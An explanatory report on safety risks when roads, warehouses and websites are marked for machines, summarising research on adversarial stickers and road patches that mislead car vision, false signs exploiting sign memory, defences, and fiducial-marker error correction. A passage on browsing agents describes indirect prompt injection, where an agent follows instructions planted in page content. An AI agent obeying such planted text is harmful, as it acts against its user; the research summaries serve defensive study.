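# Safety risks from environments altered to be legible to machines

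## What it means to make an environment readable by machines

A machine-readable environment is a place or web page that people have made or arranged so that software can extract its meaning reliably. Roads are becoming machine-readable. In *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), a chapter of California's traffic manual, the state's transport department, Caltrans, asks agencies that want to accommodate automated vehicles to consider lane lines at least 6 inches wide, dashes and gaps of uniform length, and extra contrast on pale pavement. Amazon sticks a grid of coded markers to its warehouse floors, and a wheeled robot called Hercules reads them with a camera to work out where it is and to find the shelves it has to carry. In an example from Google's *General structured data guidelines*, a web page with a recipe for banana bread holds, besides the text that cooks read, a block of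 labelled facts for search engines: the name of the dish, the address of a video, and an average rating of 4.7 from 123 ratings.

The codes on the warehouse floor are fiducial markers, printed geometric codes that a machine with a camera uses to work out its position or identify an object. The block behind the recipe is structured data, labelled facts embedded in a web page for software and usually not shown to visitors. Radio tags and HD maps also make an environment readable by machines. HD maps are detailed stored maps of lanes, signs and kerbs that an automated vehicle compares with what it senses. The safety risks come from information that is false, out of date or missing, and from how much a machine does based on it.

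The practice is already common on the web. Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), a chapter of a yearly survey of how websites are built, found structured data on 50% of home pages. Road agencies started later. According to Maryland DOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2024), the federal traffic manual of December 2023 was the first US regulatory standards document with guidance for agencies on preparing roads for automated vehicles. The guidance is optional, and most of it concerns paint, signs and upkeep.

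### Enveloping

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) extended the word to the general practice by which people shape that space around a machine of limited ability. His example is the dishwasher, a closed, waterproof box with racks that hold the plates. The mechanism inside only has to spray and drain, rather than handle plates at a sink as a person would.

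Floridi argued that enveloping had spread from such boxes and from factory floors into everyday environments. In his view, drones and driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, rather than because engineers had produced anything like human intelligence. He also warned that people may have to adjust to their machines because the machines will not work otherwise.

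Machines also succeed by becoming more capable, and a more capable machine needs less enveloping. Amazon's Hercules robot reads floor codes and stays in areas that only authorised specialists may enter, while the company's newer Proteus robot moves freely around a site and uses sensors to avoid obstacles. People still add labels for more capable machines, partly because reading a label takes less work than working out the same fact from a picture. For example, an AI agent (a language model that takes actions, such as browsing or buying, on a user's behalf) can look at a picture of a web page much as a person does. In their advice to site owners, *Build agent-friendly websites*, Kulikowski and More call that method slow and expensive and recommend it as a backup.

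In *Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)*, Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues (2025) apply enveloping to websites. They want owners to rebuild their sites for AI agents with structured data, well-documented software interfaces and llms.txt, a proposed file in which a website describes itself to language models. Their evidence includes a 2023 dataset of tasks on real websites, whose makers found that a page's raw code often holds thousands of elements, too many for the language models of the time to process directly. Floridi and colleagues expect a virtuous circle in which more agents lead to better-prepared sites, which in turn make agents more useful. This had barely begun for llms.txt by 2025, when the Web Almanac found the file on about 2% of sites. About 43% of those files contained traces of just two search-optimisation plug-ins, so some owners may not know they have a file that needs to be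 kept accurate.

Enveloping includes physical changes to an environment as well as machine-readable marks. IEEE Spectrum's *Remaking the World for Robots* describes Moxi, a one-handed hospital robot that cannot climb stairs or open every kind of door. Its makers hope that hospitals will change their door handles and organise supplies around ramps. Unlike a door handle, a sign, tag or map carries information that someone could falsify, and a machine may have no other source for it. Floridi, in *Enveloping the World*, observed that in highly enveloped settings such as financial markets, the machine-readable data are sometimes the only relevant data, and software acts on them in fractions of a second. In such cases, a person has no other relevant data to check them against and no time to do so.

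### Three kinds of marking

Markings differ in whom they serve, and the difference decides who is likely to notice a mistake.

Road agencies put up stop signs for people, and cameras now read them too. A survey of the field, *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists what a driving system has to detect: lane lines, kerbs, medians, signs, traffic lights, stop lines, crosswalks, arrows and words painted on the road, and sometimes cones and temporary barriers. Each item defines the shape of the road, limits where a vehicle can go, or states a rule. Nearly everything on the list is older than automated driving. Web pages similarly have labels that screen readers read aloud so that blind visitors know what a button does. On its *Publishers and Developers* page, OpenAI asks site owners to add such labels because the agent in its Atlas browser uses them to interpret pages.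 Sighted visitors never see these labels, but people who use screen readers hear them and can notice a wrong one.

Other markings, such as the 6-inch lane line, are designed to serve both people and machines. Caltrans says everything on its list is meant to help driving systems and may also benefit human drivers. The list includes the refresh rate of electronic signs and signals. LEDs can flicker too fast for a person to notice, but a camera with a short exposure may capture some of them while they are dark. Google's plus codes, short codes for places that have no street address, also serve both people and machines, since a person can read one aloud and a computer can look it up.

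Other markings are for machines alone. A radio tag sends a stored number when it receives a signal from a tag reader. Structured data is in the code of a web page, and Google's *Providing Structured Data* describes the most common format, JSON-LD, as "invisible structured data". People can see the floor codes in a warehouse but learn nothing from them. Road signs may also carry scanning graphics meant for driving systems. Caltrans requires that these graphics be invisible to the human eye and that the sign look no less clear to road users.

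Markings that only machines can read are the hardest for people to check, because people usually notice faults in markings while using them. Thousands of drivers pass a stop sign each day, and if somebody paints it over, one of them will probably report it. California's rule has a good reason, which is to keep signs legible for drivers, but it also means that no driver can see when a hidden code is wrong.

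Google has tried to restore the human check by forbidding site owners to mark up anything that readers of the page cannot see. If the hidden data include a performer, for example, the visible text must describe the same performer. Google's tools catch most technical errors, such as a badly formed block, but Google concedes that its quality rules, including the one about visible content, "are not easily testable using an automated tool". Software has trouble detecting false data that are well formed, and readers who might well recognize the data as false never see them.

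### How a machine takes in its surroundings

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on the sensing systems of automated vehicles, describes how these vehicles usually process a camera image. A neural network turns the image into a set of detections, each with a box that marks a region of the image, a label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. A planning program uses the detections and other data to work out a route and a speed, and a control program steers and brakes. Every stage relies on the output of the stage before it, so a wrong label can make the vehicle steer wrongly. The confidence score measures how strongly the network favours a label, not whether the label is right, so a label with a high score can still be wrong.

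Many vehicles combine camera images with data from other sensors, such as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. One method matches each box drawn around an object in the lidar data with the overlapping box in the camera image. This helps confirm that an object is there, but it helps less with reading a sign, because the wording comes mainly from the camera.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Typically, software cuts the image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers in the same form the model uses for words. The model then processes the image and the question together and produces its answer piece by piece. Its answers are not limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can describe an unfamiliar scene or read a handwritten notice. This flexibility also means that the model receives words in the scene alongside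 the words of its user.

An AI agent also acts on what it reads, in a loop. It reads a page, chooses a step such as a click, and reads the result. Kulikowski and More describe three main views of a page that an agent can use. One is a screenshot, in which a vision model identifies buttons and boxes by their size, colour and position. Another is the page's code, where an agent will assume that a "Buy Now" button nested inside a product's container belongs to that product. The third is the accessibility tree, the browser's summary of every control's role, name and state. Current agents compare several views because each has gaps. For example, code may not reveal that a plain box works as a button, and a screenshot does not show where a button leads. A proposed standard called WebMCP would let a site declare its functions to agents directly. Much of what an agent reads in these ways comes from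 strangers, which makes possible indirect prompt injection, where the system follows an instruction placed in content as if its user had given it.

Security engineers call these openings a system's *attack surface*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as every point on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data from it. Affecting the system is the part that matters for machines that read their surroundings, so attack surface here means all the points where an outsider can feed a system something that changes its behaviour. Most such points on an ordinary computer are network connections, but a vehicle's include every sign along its route and a browsing agent's include every page it opens.

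NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's output to one the attacker chose. Similar here means that the distance between the two inputs is small by some chosen measure. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern designed to make a vision model misread a scene. People can often see the patch but may take it for a sticker or graffiti.

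A false marking can mislead even a machine that reads it correctly. If somebody puts up a convincing sign with the wrong speed limit, a vehicle with a flawless vision model will read the sign correctly and still drive at the wrong speed. A false rating in structured data can mislead a machine in the same way. Better recognition helps against adversarial examples but not against well-made false markings. To detect those, the machine needs evidence about who made the marking or whether it fits other facts.

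### Three ways a marking goes wrong

Someone falsifies a marking by making or altering it so that it misleads. IEEE Spectrum's column raised the possibility of vandals changing road signs so that automated vehicles misinterpret them. On the web, Google's guidelines forbid using structured data to present fake reviews or impersonate another organisation.

Outdated markings, made in good faith but left in place after conditions changed, can mislead machines without any attacker. Caltrans warns that at roadworks, old lines that crews have not fully removed, and the scars that removal leaves in the pavement, can cause driving systems to position the vehicle wrongly. Caltrans' companion chapter, *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), explains that this affects machines more than people because driving systems have a limited ability to fill gaps in the cues they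 get from signs and markings. It advises agencies to replace worn devices promptly and remove those that no longer serve a purpose.

*Highway Readiness Assessment for SAE Levels of Automation and V2X Notification* (2026) offers some support for the emphasis on upkeep. It uses an expert survey to build a readiness score for automated driving and applies the score to a highway corridor. Roadworks and poor maintenance caused the largest drops in the score. Because the score rests on what experts consider important, the result shows where specialists expect trouble and does not measure how often vehicles fail.

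Outdated markings also build up on websites, though most are harmless. Google removed its search box for individual sites from its results in November 2024, but the markup behind it was still one of the two most common types on home pages in the Web Almanac's 2025 count. Site owners didn't need to delete it, and evidently most did not. An outdated price or opening time would do more damage, and would remain for the same reason.

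An unavailable marking is one that the machine cannot read when it needs to, for example because snow covers the lane lines or a map server stops responding. What happens next depends on the default the designers chose. On the web, a file called robots.txt tells crawlers (programs that collect pages) which parts of a site they may visit. If the file does not exist, as on 13% of sites in the same count, crawlers by default may go anywhere. If the server returns an error instead, search engines may temporarily treat the whole site as closed. Designers of physical machines face the same choice with more at stake. Amazon coordinates thousands of Hercules robots at each of its sites through central planning software, which is a possible single point of failure (one component whose loss or corruption disables everything that depends on it). Amazon has programmed the robots to respond safely if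 the electricity fails.

The right remedy depends on why a marking fails. Proof of who made a marking exposes a forgery but not a stale sign, which is genuine. Replacing worn signs every spring will not stop someone from altering one in June. When a marking is missing, the machine needs another source of information or a safe way to stop. NIST's taxonomy makes a related distinction between attacks on integrity, which make a system produce wrong outputs, and attacks on availability, which deny people timely use of it. Both are deliberate by definition, so the taxonomy does not cover neglect, although neglect may well be the most common of the three on the road.

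### Where the subject ends

The subject covers changes to the things a sensor is meant to read, such as repainting a line, covering a sign, editing a map, or leaving any of them to decay. It excludes interference with the sensor alone, such as jamming a radar, dazzling a camera, or firing laser pulses at a lidar to make it detect objects that do not exist, because the sign and the road stay as they were.

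Reviews of vehicle security often group attacks differently. *SoK* (2025), a different review from the one by Khan and colleagues, separates direct physical attacks on sensor hardware from attacks that manipulate sensor data. Its table of physical sensor attacks lists image patches together with infrared light. That grouping suits engineers who want to trace how an error spreads through a vehicle. For people who maintain roads, patches and infrared light are very different problems, because a road crew can find and remove a patch but light leaves nothing behind.

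Projected light is harder to classify. This report covers images projected onto a wall or road surface, but not light aimed into the camera lens. A projected image changes the scene the camera is meant to read, even though it disappears when the projector is switched off.

In what NIST calls poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns, which may include pages gathered from the public web. Poisoning falls outside the scope of this report because the harm happens before the machine uses any marking to find its way. Backdoor attacks fall partly within scope, because they need both tampered training data and a matching pattern in what the model sees later, and only the pattern counts as an altered environment. Ordinary computer intrusion also falls partly within scope. How an attacker got the password to a map company's database is a matter for conventional security,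 but the false lane that vehicles then receive is a falsified marking.

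## Altered road markings and traffic signs

Signs and lane lines are in public places, so an attacker can alter them without breaking into a vehicle's computer. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly used printed patterns to make vision models misread signs and lanes. They have much less evidence about how real vehicles respond. In tests on commercial cars, attempts to hide a real sign have mostly failed, while a smaller number of attempts to fool the car with false signs have mostly succeeded.

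### Why a pattern that drivers ignore can change a model's output

Training a vision model to label its training pictures correctly does not make it rely on the same features as people. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They generated images that imitated a stop sign but lacked one of its features, and tested them on 100 people and a detection model. When the word "STOP" was missing, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the images and the model did in 82%. When the octagonal shape was missing, the model's figure fell to 62%. People relied most on the text, while the model relied more on shape and colour. The team made only three designs for each missing feature and had tuned them to fool detectors, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about ordinary signs.

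An attacker's software finds a misleading pattern by adjusting an image many times and keeping the changes that raise the model's score for the wrong label. The result doesn't have to look like the wrong sign to a person, because only the score guides the search. Researchers can find such patterns fairly reliably, but *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says there is no widely accepted explanation of why they work.

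Changes that mislead a vision system can be too small to notice in an image file. On a road, they have to survive printing and still register with a camera at different distances and angles and in different light, so drivers can usually see them too. Researchers have therefore disguised them as things that drivers ignore. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes changes to a stop sign that resemble graffiti. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes changes that resemble dirt on a repaired stretch of road.

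Dirt and graffiti can cover part of a sign, but they are unlikely to match a model's weaknesses by chance. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, random textures left collision rates unchanged, while optimised patterns misled all four models in the same test.

### Early tests, 2017 to 2021

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and showed images of it to a classifier, a model that assigns one label to an image. The classifier assigned the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In one example, a classifier labeled an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

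Both percentages are attack success rates, the share of trials in which the system did what the attacker intended. These rates depend on how researchers define a trial and a success. Here, each image or frame was a trial, and it counted as a success if the classifier gave it the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The researchers built the classifiers themselves and used the car only to carry the camera.

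The classifiers also worked on images already cropped to the sign, whereas a driving system first needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, but Eykholt's group soon extended its method to YOLO, a widely used family of detectors.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of altered speed-limit signs on a production car. The team, from the car-electronics company Harman, screened about 1,500 altered signs and printed only a small selection of the most promising. On a test track, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader, and they did so on almost every lap. Because these signs had already passed the screening, the rate for all the candidates would probably be much lower. The team counted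 a sign as a success if it made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, which some signs unexpectedly did, and as a failure if the car showed no reaction to it. Researchers trying to hide signs from the car would count no reaction as a success.

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab placed small stickers on a road surface. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reported that a Tesla Model S 75 then steered towards the opposite lane. The lab had at first found Autopilot's lane recognition robust. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* suggested that Tesla had trained the system on broken and partly hidden lines, and described that robustness as a source of the weakness. Software that can follow a badly worn line has to accept weak evidence that a line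 exists, which a few stickers can supply. Better-maintained lines might let engineers require stronger evidence, but cars also have to cope with roads whose markings are worn.

Tesla replied that the scenario was not realistic and that it expected drivers to take over when the system failed to recognise a lane, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Sato and colleagues objected that Keen Lab had used a stretch of road without lane lines, whereas lane-centring systems are meant for roads that have them. When Sato's team digitally added false lines to recordings of roads with real lines, the attack succeeded in only 2.5% of scenarios with the shortest false lines they tried and in about 54% with the longest.

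The team's own road patches did far better. The team attacked openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a typical driver's reaction time, because a driver could prevent a slower departure. One misread camera frame would not be enough, because openpilot limits how quickly the steering can turn. At 45 mph, a single wrong frame would move the car sideways by about 0.3 millimetres at most. The pattern therefore had to keep working while the car drifted and the camera's view of the road changed.

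The researchers digitally added patterned patches to 40 short recordings of real drives and tried to push the car off course in each, once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. At least 97.5% of the attempts succeeded, after about 0.9 seconds on average. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. For all but the most visible version of the patches, fewer than 15% of 100 people surveyed said they would take over the steering 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded.

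The physical evidence is more limited. The team printed a model road at 1:12 scale and pointed openpilot's real camera at it. The steering command was within 5% of the intended one, and the effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. In a separate test, a full-size Toyota Camry hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. For those runs, the researchers fed false lane data directly into the car's software instead of putting a pattern on the road, partly to avoid blocking a public road. The Camry runs therefore show what happens after a lane detector fails, but not how often a full-size printed patch would make it fail.

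The car's other safety features helped little in the ten runs. Automatic emergency braking never activated. The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average less than half a second before impact. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detector that the attack had corrupted.

### Hiding signs from commercial cars

A misread marking does not always change what a vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites an earlier finding that an attack can make a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the complete driving system. This can happen if, for example, tracking software carries an earlier detection forward. Errors can also affect driving more than a test of the detector alone suggests. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World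 Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compared four types of lane detector and found that the standard accuracy scores did not reflect how well each type withstood attacks during driving.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on commercially available cars. The team chose three published methods for hiding signs, all of which had worked on models other than those they were designed for. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the methods with the inventors' advice.

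The four cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the researchers tested two versions of each of the three methods, each version prepared on a different publicly available detector because the carmakers' software is secret. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

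Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Those papers' results also did not predict which method would do best. A method with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes, while the method with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

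The low average understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable car. Two of the six attacks on its stop-sign reader succeeded every time, and the other four failed. The same car read its speed-limit signs correctly throughout. The researchers could not explain the difference without access to the software, but they suggested that the carmaker might have adjusted detection separately for different signs. They reported their results to all the manufacturers before publication.

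Wang and colleagues judged success by what the car's dashboard displayed. A stop symbol had to appear before the car passed the sign, and a new speed limit had to appear as the car passed. This is a better test than counting misread frames because it measures what the driver sees, but it doesn't show whether any car would have braked. The test also didn't cover higher speeds, poor light or attackers with access to a carmaker's software.

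The team estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. That figure seems too high, because it counts every car sold by the five brands that might have been in the test, while the researchers drove only one model from each of four brands.

### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory after the signs were removed. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the empty spot. A stop symbol stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared once the car got there. The researchers called this design *spatial memorization* because the car keeps a sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location, however long that takes. Ordinary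 tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of its disappearance.

The car stores the signs it detects because a sign still applies even if a truck blocks the camera's view of it just before the car reaches it. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign, since the pattern must work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. It also makes it easier to show the car a false sign, since the car has to detect it only once.

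Suppose a car has *n* chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. If the chances are independent, the attacker hides a real sign with probability *pⁿ* and gets a false sign into the car's memory with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The table gives the results for 20 chances, which a car would have if a sign were in view for five seconds and the car needed a quarter of a second to register it.

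| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign for all 20 moments | Showing a false sign at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | 18% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 88% |
| 50% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

If each moment were independent, an attack that works 90% of the time would hide the sign on only about one approach in eight. Real moments are not fully independent, because the light and the pattern stay nearly the same from one to the next, and a pattern that works at one distance will often work a metre closer. Hiding a sign is therefore easier than the table suggests, and creating a false one is somewhat harder.

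Wang and colleagues reassessed the three hiding methods with a more detailed version of this formula, which uses separate success rates for each stretch of the approach. They printed the patterns, filmed them outdoors, and ran the footage through the detectors each method was designed to fool. One method succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a car with memory was 6.6%. For another, the figures were 47.5% and 5.2%. For the most successful method, they were 87.1% and 45.1%, so memory alone would not stop a strong attack by somebody who knows the model. The inventors of that method had also designed a false sign, and its estimated success was 87.6%.

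Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. The car that did not remember stop signs resisted all six attempts to hide one, while the only vulnerable car did remember them. Differences between the carmakers' detectors probably matter too, but nobody outside the companies can examine those detectors.

Tests on real cars have since given some support to the prediction about false signs. Ma and colleagues designed images that detectors mistake for signs but most people do not, and tested them on two commercial cars from leading brands. They drove each car past ten times for each position of the image, making sure that it retained nothing from the previous run. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. One displayed a 5 km/h speed limit, and the other a warning about children crossing. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the team's imitation stop sign for a real one,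 compared with 90% who judged a genuine sign to be real.

These results are not directly comparable with Wang's because the methods, cars and signs differ. Both teams tested only what the dashboard displayed. In many cars the display only informs the driver, who can see that a 5 km/h limit on a fast road makes no sense. A car that adjusts its own speed to the signs it reads would need some other protection, such as ignoring limits below a set speed or checking them against a stored map.

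### From a misread marking to a moving vehicle

Ma and colleagues tested in a simulator whether false stop signs would make a car stop. Their own design stopped the car in all ten runs, while three earlier designs never did. Detectors recognised one of the earlier designs only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection can therefore make the car stop only if it comes while the car still has time to act.

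Other recent studies attack end-to-end driving software, in which one trained system turns camera images into a planned path. Such software may never produce a separate label like "stop sign", so researchers have to measure the path itself. *Off the Rails* tests four of these planners on a benchmark made from recorded drives. It compares an optimised pattern with random textures on a single recording. The optimised pattern's success rate was 100%, but a random pattern also scored 100% against one planner, so the score counted harmless changes as successes.

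A single pattern had less effect when it had to work across many recordings. For one planner, performance fell by at most 3.3% and the collision rate stayed at or below 3.7%. *Off the Rails* attributes this to the difficulty of finding one pattern that works in many scenes, not to the planner being robust in general. The same planner did much worse when the attacker could change the camera images directly. Someone who alters a road has less control than that, but may need to succeed at only one junction.

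Another drawback of recorded drives is that the camera's images are fixed in advance. On a real road, steering changes what the camera records next, so a small error can grow or the car can correct it. *AD²* (2026) tests end-to-end driving agents with this kind of feedback and proposes a detector for attacks on their cameras. It describes earlier research of this type as very limited.

Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines onto a track where small research cars were travelling at one to two metres per second. The cars steered well away from their normal path. Their computers showed almost no extra load, so a monitor for overloaded hardware would not have detected the attack. Each car had one camera, no other sensor to check it against, and no special defences. The test shows that a false marking can steer a physical vehicle off course, but a full-size car has more ways to detect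 the error.

Much of the market has not been publicly tested. Wang's team found evidence of sign-reading cameras in 13 of the 15 best-selling US brands of 2023. It tested cars from four of these five brands: Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. The other eight of the 13 were Ford, Honda, Kia, Jeep, GMC, Ram, BMW and Volkswagen. Ma's team did not name the two brands it tested, so either could be among those eight. Sato and colleagues could not tell whether their road patches would work on Tesla's or General Motors' systems, because openpilot was the only production system with public code. Keen Lab's Tesla result dates from 2019, and none of the later tests measured how a current Tesla steers. None of these teams tested a robotaxi, which typically compares its camera data with lidar data and an HD map.

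### Defences against patches

The simplest defence slightly alters every camera image before the model receives it, for example by compressing or blurring it, to try to destroy the attack pattern. Sato and colleagues tested five such methods on their road patches. At settings that did not impair normal driving, 99% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane when there was no attack. Most of these methods come from research on image changes too faint for people to notice, and slight blurring does not remove a pattern large enough to survive printing.

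Another defence is to find suspicious regions of the image and remove them. Ma and colleagues tested three programs that do this on their false signs. With the least aggressive, NAPGuard, the detector found 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of attacks still succeeded. With the most aggressive, NutNet, the share of successful attacks fell to 44%, but the detector found only 4% of genuine signs.

NutNet did much better in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), where it was among the best of 11 defences. It kept average precision, a score that combines finding objects with avoiding false alarms, above 80% with one, two or three patches in the scene. Without a defence, the same attack reduced the score to between about 27% and 44%, depending on the detector and the number of patches. NutNet probably did worse against Ma's images because they look natural. A traffic sign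 is a bright printed pattern, so a filter that removes a natural-looking imitation tends to remove the genuine sign too. A defence that works for pedestrians or cars may therefore be unsuitable for signs.

Developers can also train a model on attacked images so that it learns to ignore the patterns. However, according to *IPG* (2025), a patch can appear in so many places around an object that generating a new one at every training step takes too much computing. *IPG* calls comprehensive protection "an elusive goal".

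Tests of all these defences show only that they stopped certain attacks, and an attacker who knows the defence can design a new attack. Certified defences are meant to solve this problem with a mathematical proof. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) defines this proof as a guarantee of a minimum quality for the model's predictions whatever the patch looks like and wherever it lies within a permitted set of regions, which includes attacks that nobody has invented yet.

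Many of the proofs rely on masks. Suppose a patch is no larger than a certain square. Software makes many copies of the camera image and blanks out a different square in each, so that at least one square covers the patch completely, wherever it is. The model then labels every copy. The copy with the patch blanked out is the same as it would have been without the patch, so if the model labels all the masked copies of the clean image correctly, it also labels this one correctly. A patch that makes the model mislabel the full image must therefore cause a disagreement between labels, and the software can raise an alarm.

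This version of the method detects an attack but may not recover the right label, so engineers still have to decide what the car should do after an alarm. Its proof also depends on the model handling the clean image well. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier detection methods could not certify images that the model misclassified or whose masked copies received different labels. The paper's method, HiCert, extends the guarantee to some of those images.

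Other certified defences are designed to keep the prediction correct despite the patch. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computing this requires by using an efficient set of masks that is still guaranteed to cover any permitted patch. Speed matters in a car, which has to process many images a second. *CertMask* leaves video and patches of unknown size to future research, but a driving system has to handle both.

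The proofs rely on assumptions that conditions on a road don't guarantee. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* notes that a certified method may require the number of patches and their maximum size to be known in advance. An attacker has no reason to stay within those limits. In the paper's comparison, the best uncertified defences scored higher than the two certified ones, so the guarantee came with lower ordinary performance.

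A false sign poses a more basic problem because the entire sign is the attack. A mask large enough to cover it would also cover a genuine sign, and covering either one changes the model's answer, so a changed answer no longer distinguishes an attack from a normal road. Long road patches raise a similar problem, since covering them would hide much of the lane.

Certifying test images also doesn't guarantee that a car is protected in use. In the *PatchDEMUX* scheme, engineers run the certification step only when they evaluate a model, because it needs the correct answer for each image, which a car on the road doesn't have. The evaluation can establish what share of test images is safe, but not whether the image now in front of the camera is safe. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the problem of certifying patched images after deployment.

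Wang and colleagues observe that, with spatial memorization, a defence against hidden signs needs to restore the real sign only once, because the car then remembers it. A defence against false signs has to work every time the car could store one. Carmakers could require several consistent readings before the car stores a sign, which would make false signs harder to plant but real ones easier to hide.

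## Tags and codes that people cannot read

Vision models learn to recognise traffic signs from examples, but software usually reads fiducial markers, QR codes and radio tags by fixed rules. Fixed rules make misreading rarer but don't protect against a well-made false tag.

### How a drone uses a landing pad

Satellite navigation gives a drone only an approximate position for its landing pad, while a docking station may require it to land within 10 centimetres. Many drones therefore use a camera to finish the flight. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The drone flies towards stored coordinates and looks for a fiducial marker on the way. Once the software has confirmed the marker's position, the drone stops its transit flight and descends onto the marker.

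The marker is a square with a black border around a grid of black and white cells. Two common families are ArUco and AprilTag. According to *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (Tourani, Avşar and colleagues, 2025), software reads an ArUco marker by finding high-contrast squares in the image, correcting for the angle of view, reading the cells as a pattern of ones and zeros, and looking the pattern up in a stored list called a dictionary. The cells hold only an identity number. The drone's software stores what that number means, for example that marker 12 is the charging dock.

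The drone's software can also calculate the distance to the marker from how wide it appears. A marker of real width *l* appears *f·l/Z* pixels wide at a distance *Z*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-metre marker that appears 100 pixels wide is 5 metres away. A camera close to the ground cannot fit a large marker in its view, so the pad in *Precision Landing of a UAV on a Moving Platform for Outdoor Applications* (2022) has groups of markers in three sizes, and the drone tracks smaller ones as it descends.

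A QR code can hold enough data to contain a position. The warehouse-type vehicle in *Cyber Physical System Information Collection* (2023) reads its floor coordinates from QR codes. *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020) describes a mail robot for tunnels where satellite navigation does not work. Its camera scans for QR codes twice a second and passes each location number, with the previous one, to the program that decides what the robot does next.

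Machines can read radio tags without a camera. Princeton CITP's *RFID Virus Predicted* gives the example of a shop that tags every item so that a reader at the checkout can identify everything in a customer's trolley. A reader can also change the data on some tags. Tags commonly include a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data, so that the reader can detect a garbled transmission.

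### What error correction protects against

Dirt, shadow and distance can make a camera misread some of a marker's cells. A grid of 6 by 6 cells has 2³⁶ possible patterns, or about 69 billion. To allow for misreadings, designers use only a small share of them, chosen to differ from one another in many cells (Li, 2025, *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*). The number of cells in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance. If every pair in the chosen set, called a dictionary, differs in at least *d* cells, software can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 wrong cells, rounded down, because the damaged pattern is still closer to the original than to any other in the dictionary. With a minimum distance of 11, it can correct five.

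QR codes use Reed–Solomon coding, which adds extra data so that a scanner can repair damage to the code. *“Invisible” 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs*, by Snyder, Dunn and colleagues, describes a barcode for road signs in which the manufacturer 3M used the same method. One version has 12 blocks of eight bits. Six blocks hold the message, and software calculates the other six from it. Any two different messages produce codes that differ in at least seven blocks, so the scanner can repair damage to any three.

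Error correction does not detect the replacement of one valid code with another. If somebody covers a landing marker with another valid marker, the new pattern matches a valid code exactly, so the software has no error to correct or report. The same is true of a new QR code, because the program that makes it calculates the correct error-correction blocks. A clean reading is evidence that the code is undamaged, but not that the right person made it or that it belongs there.

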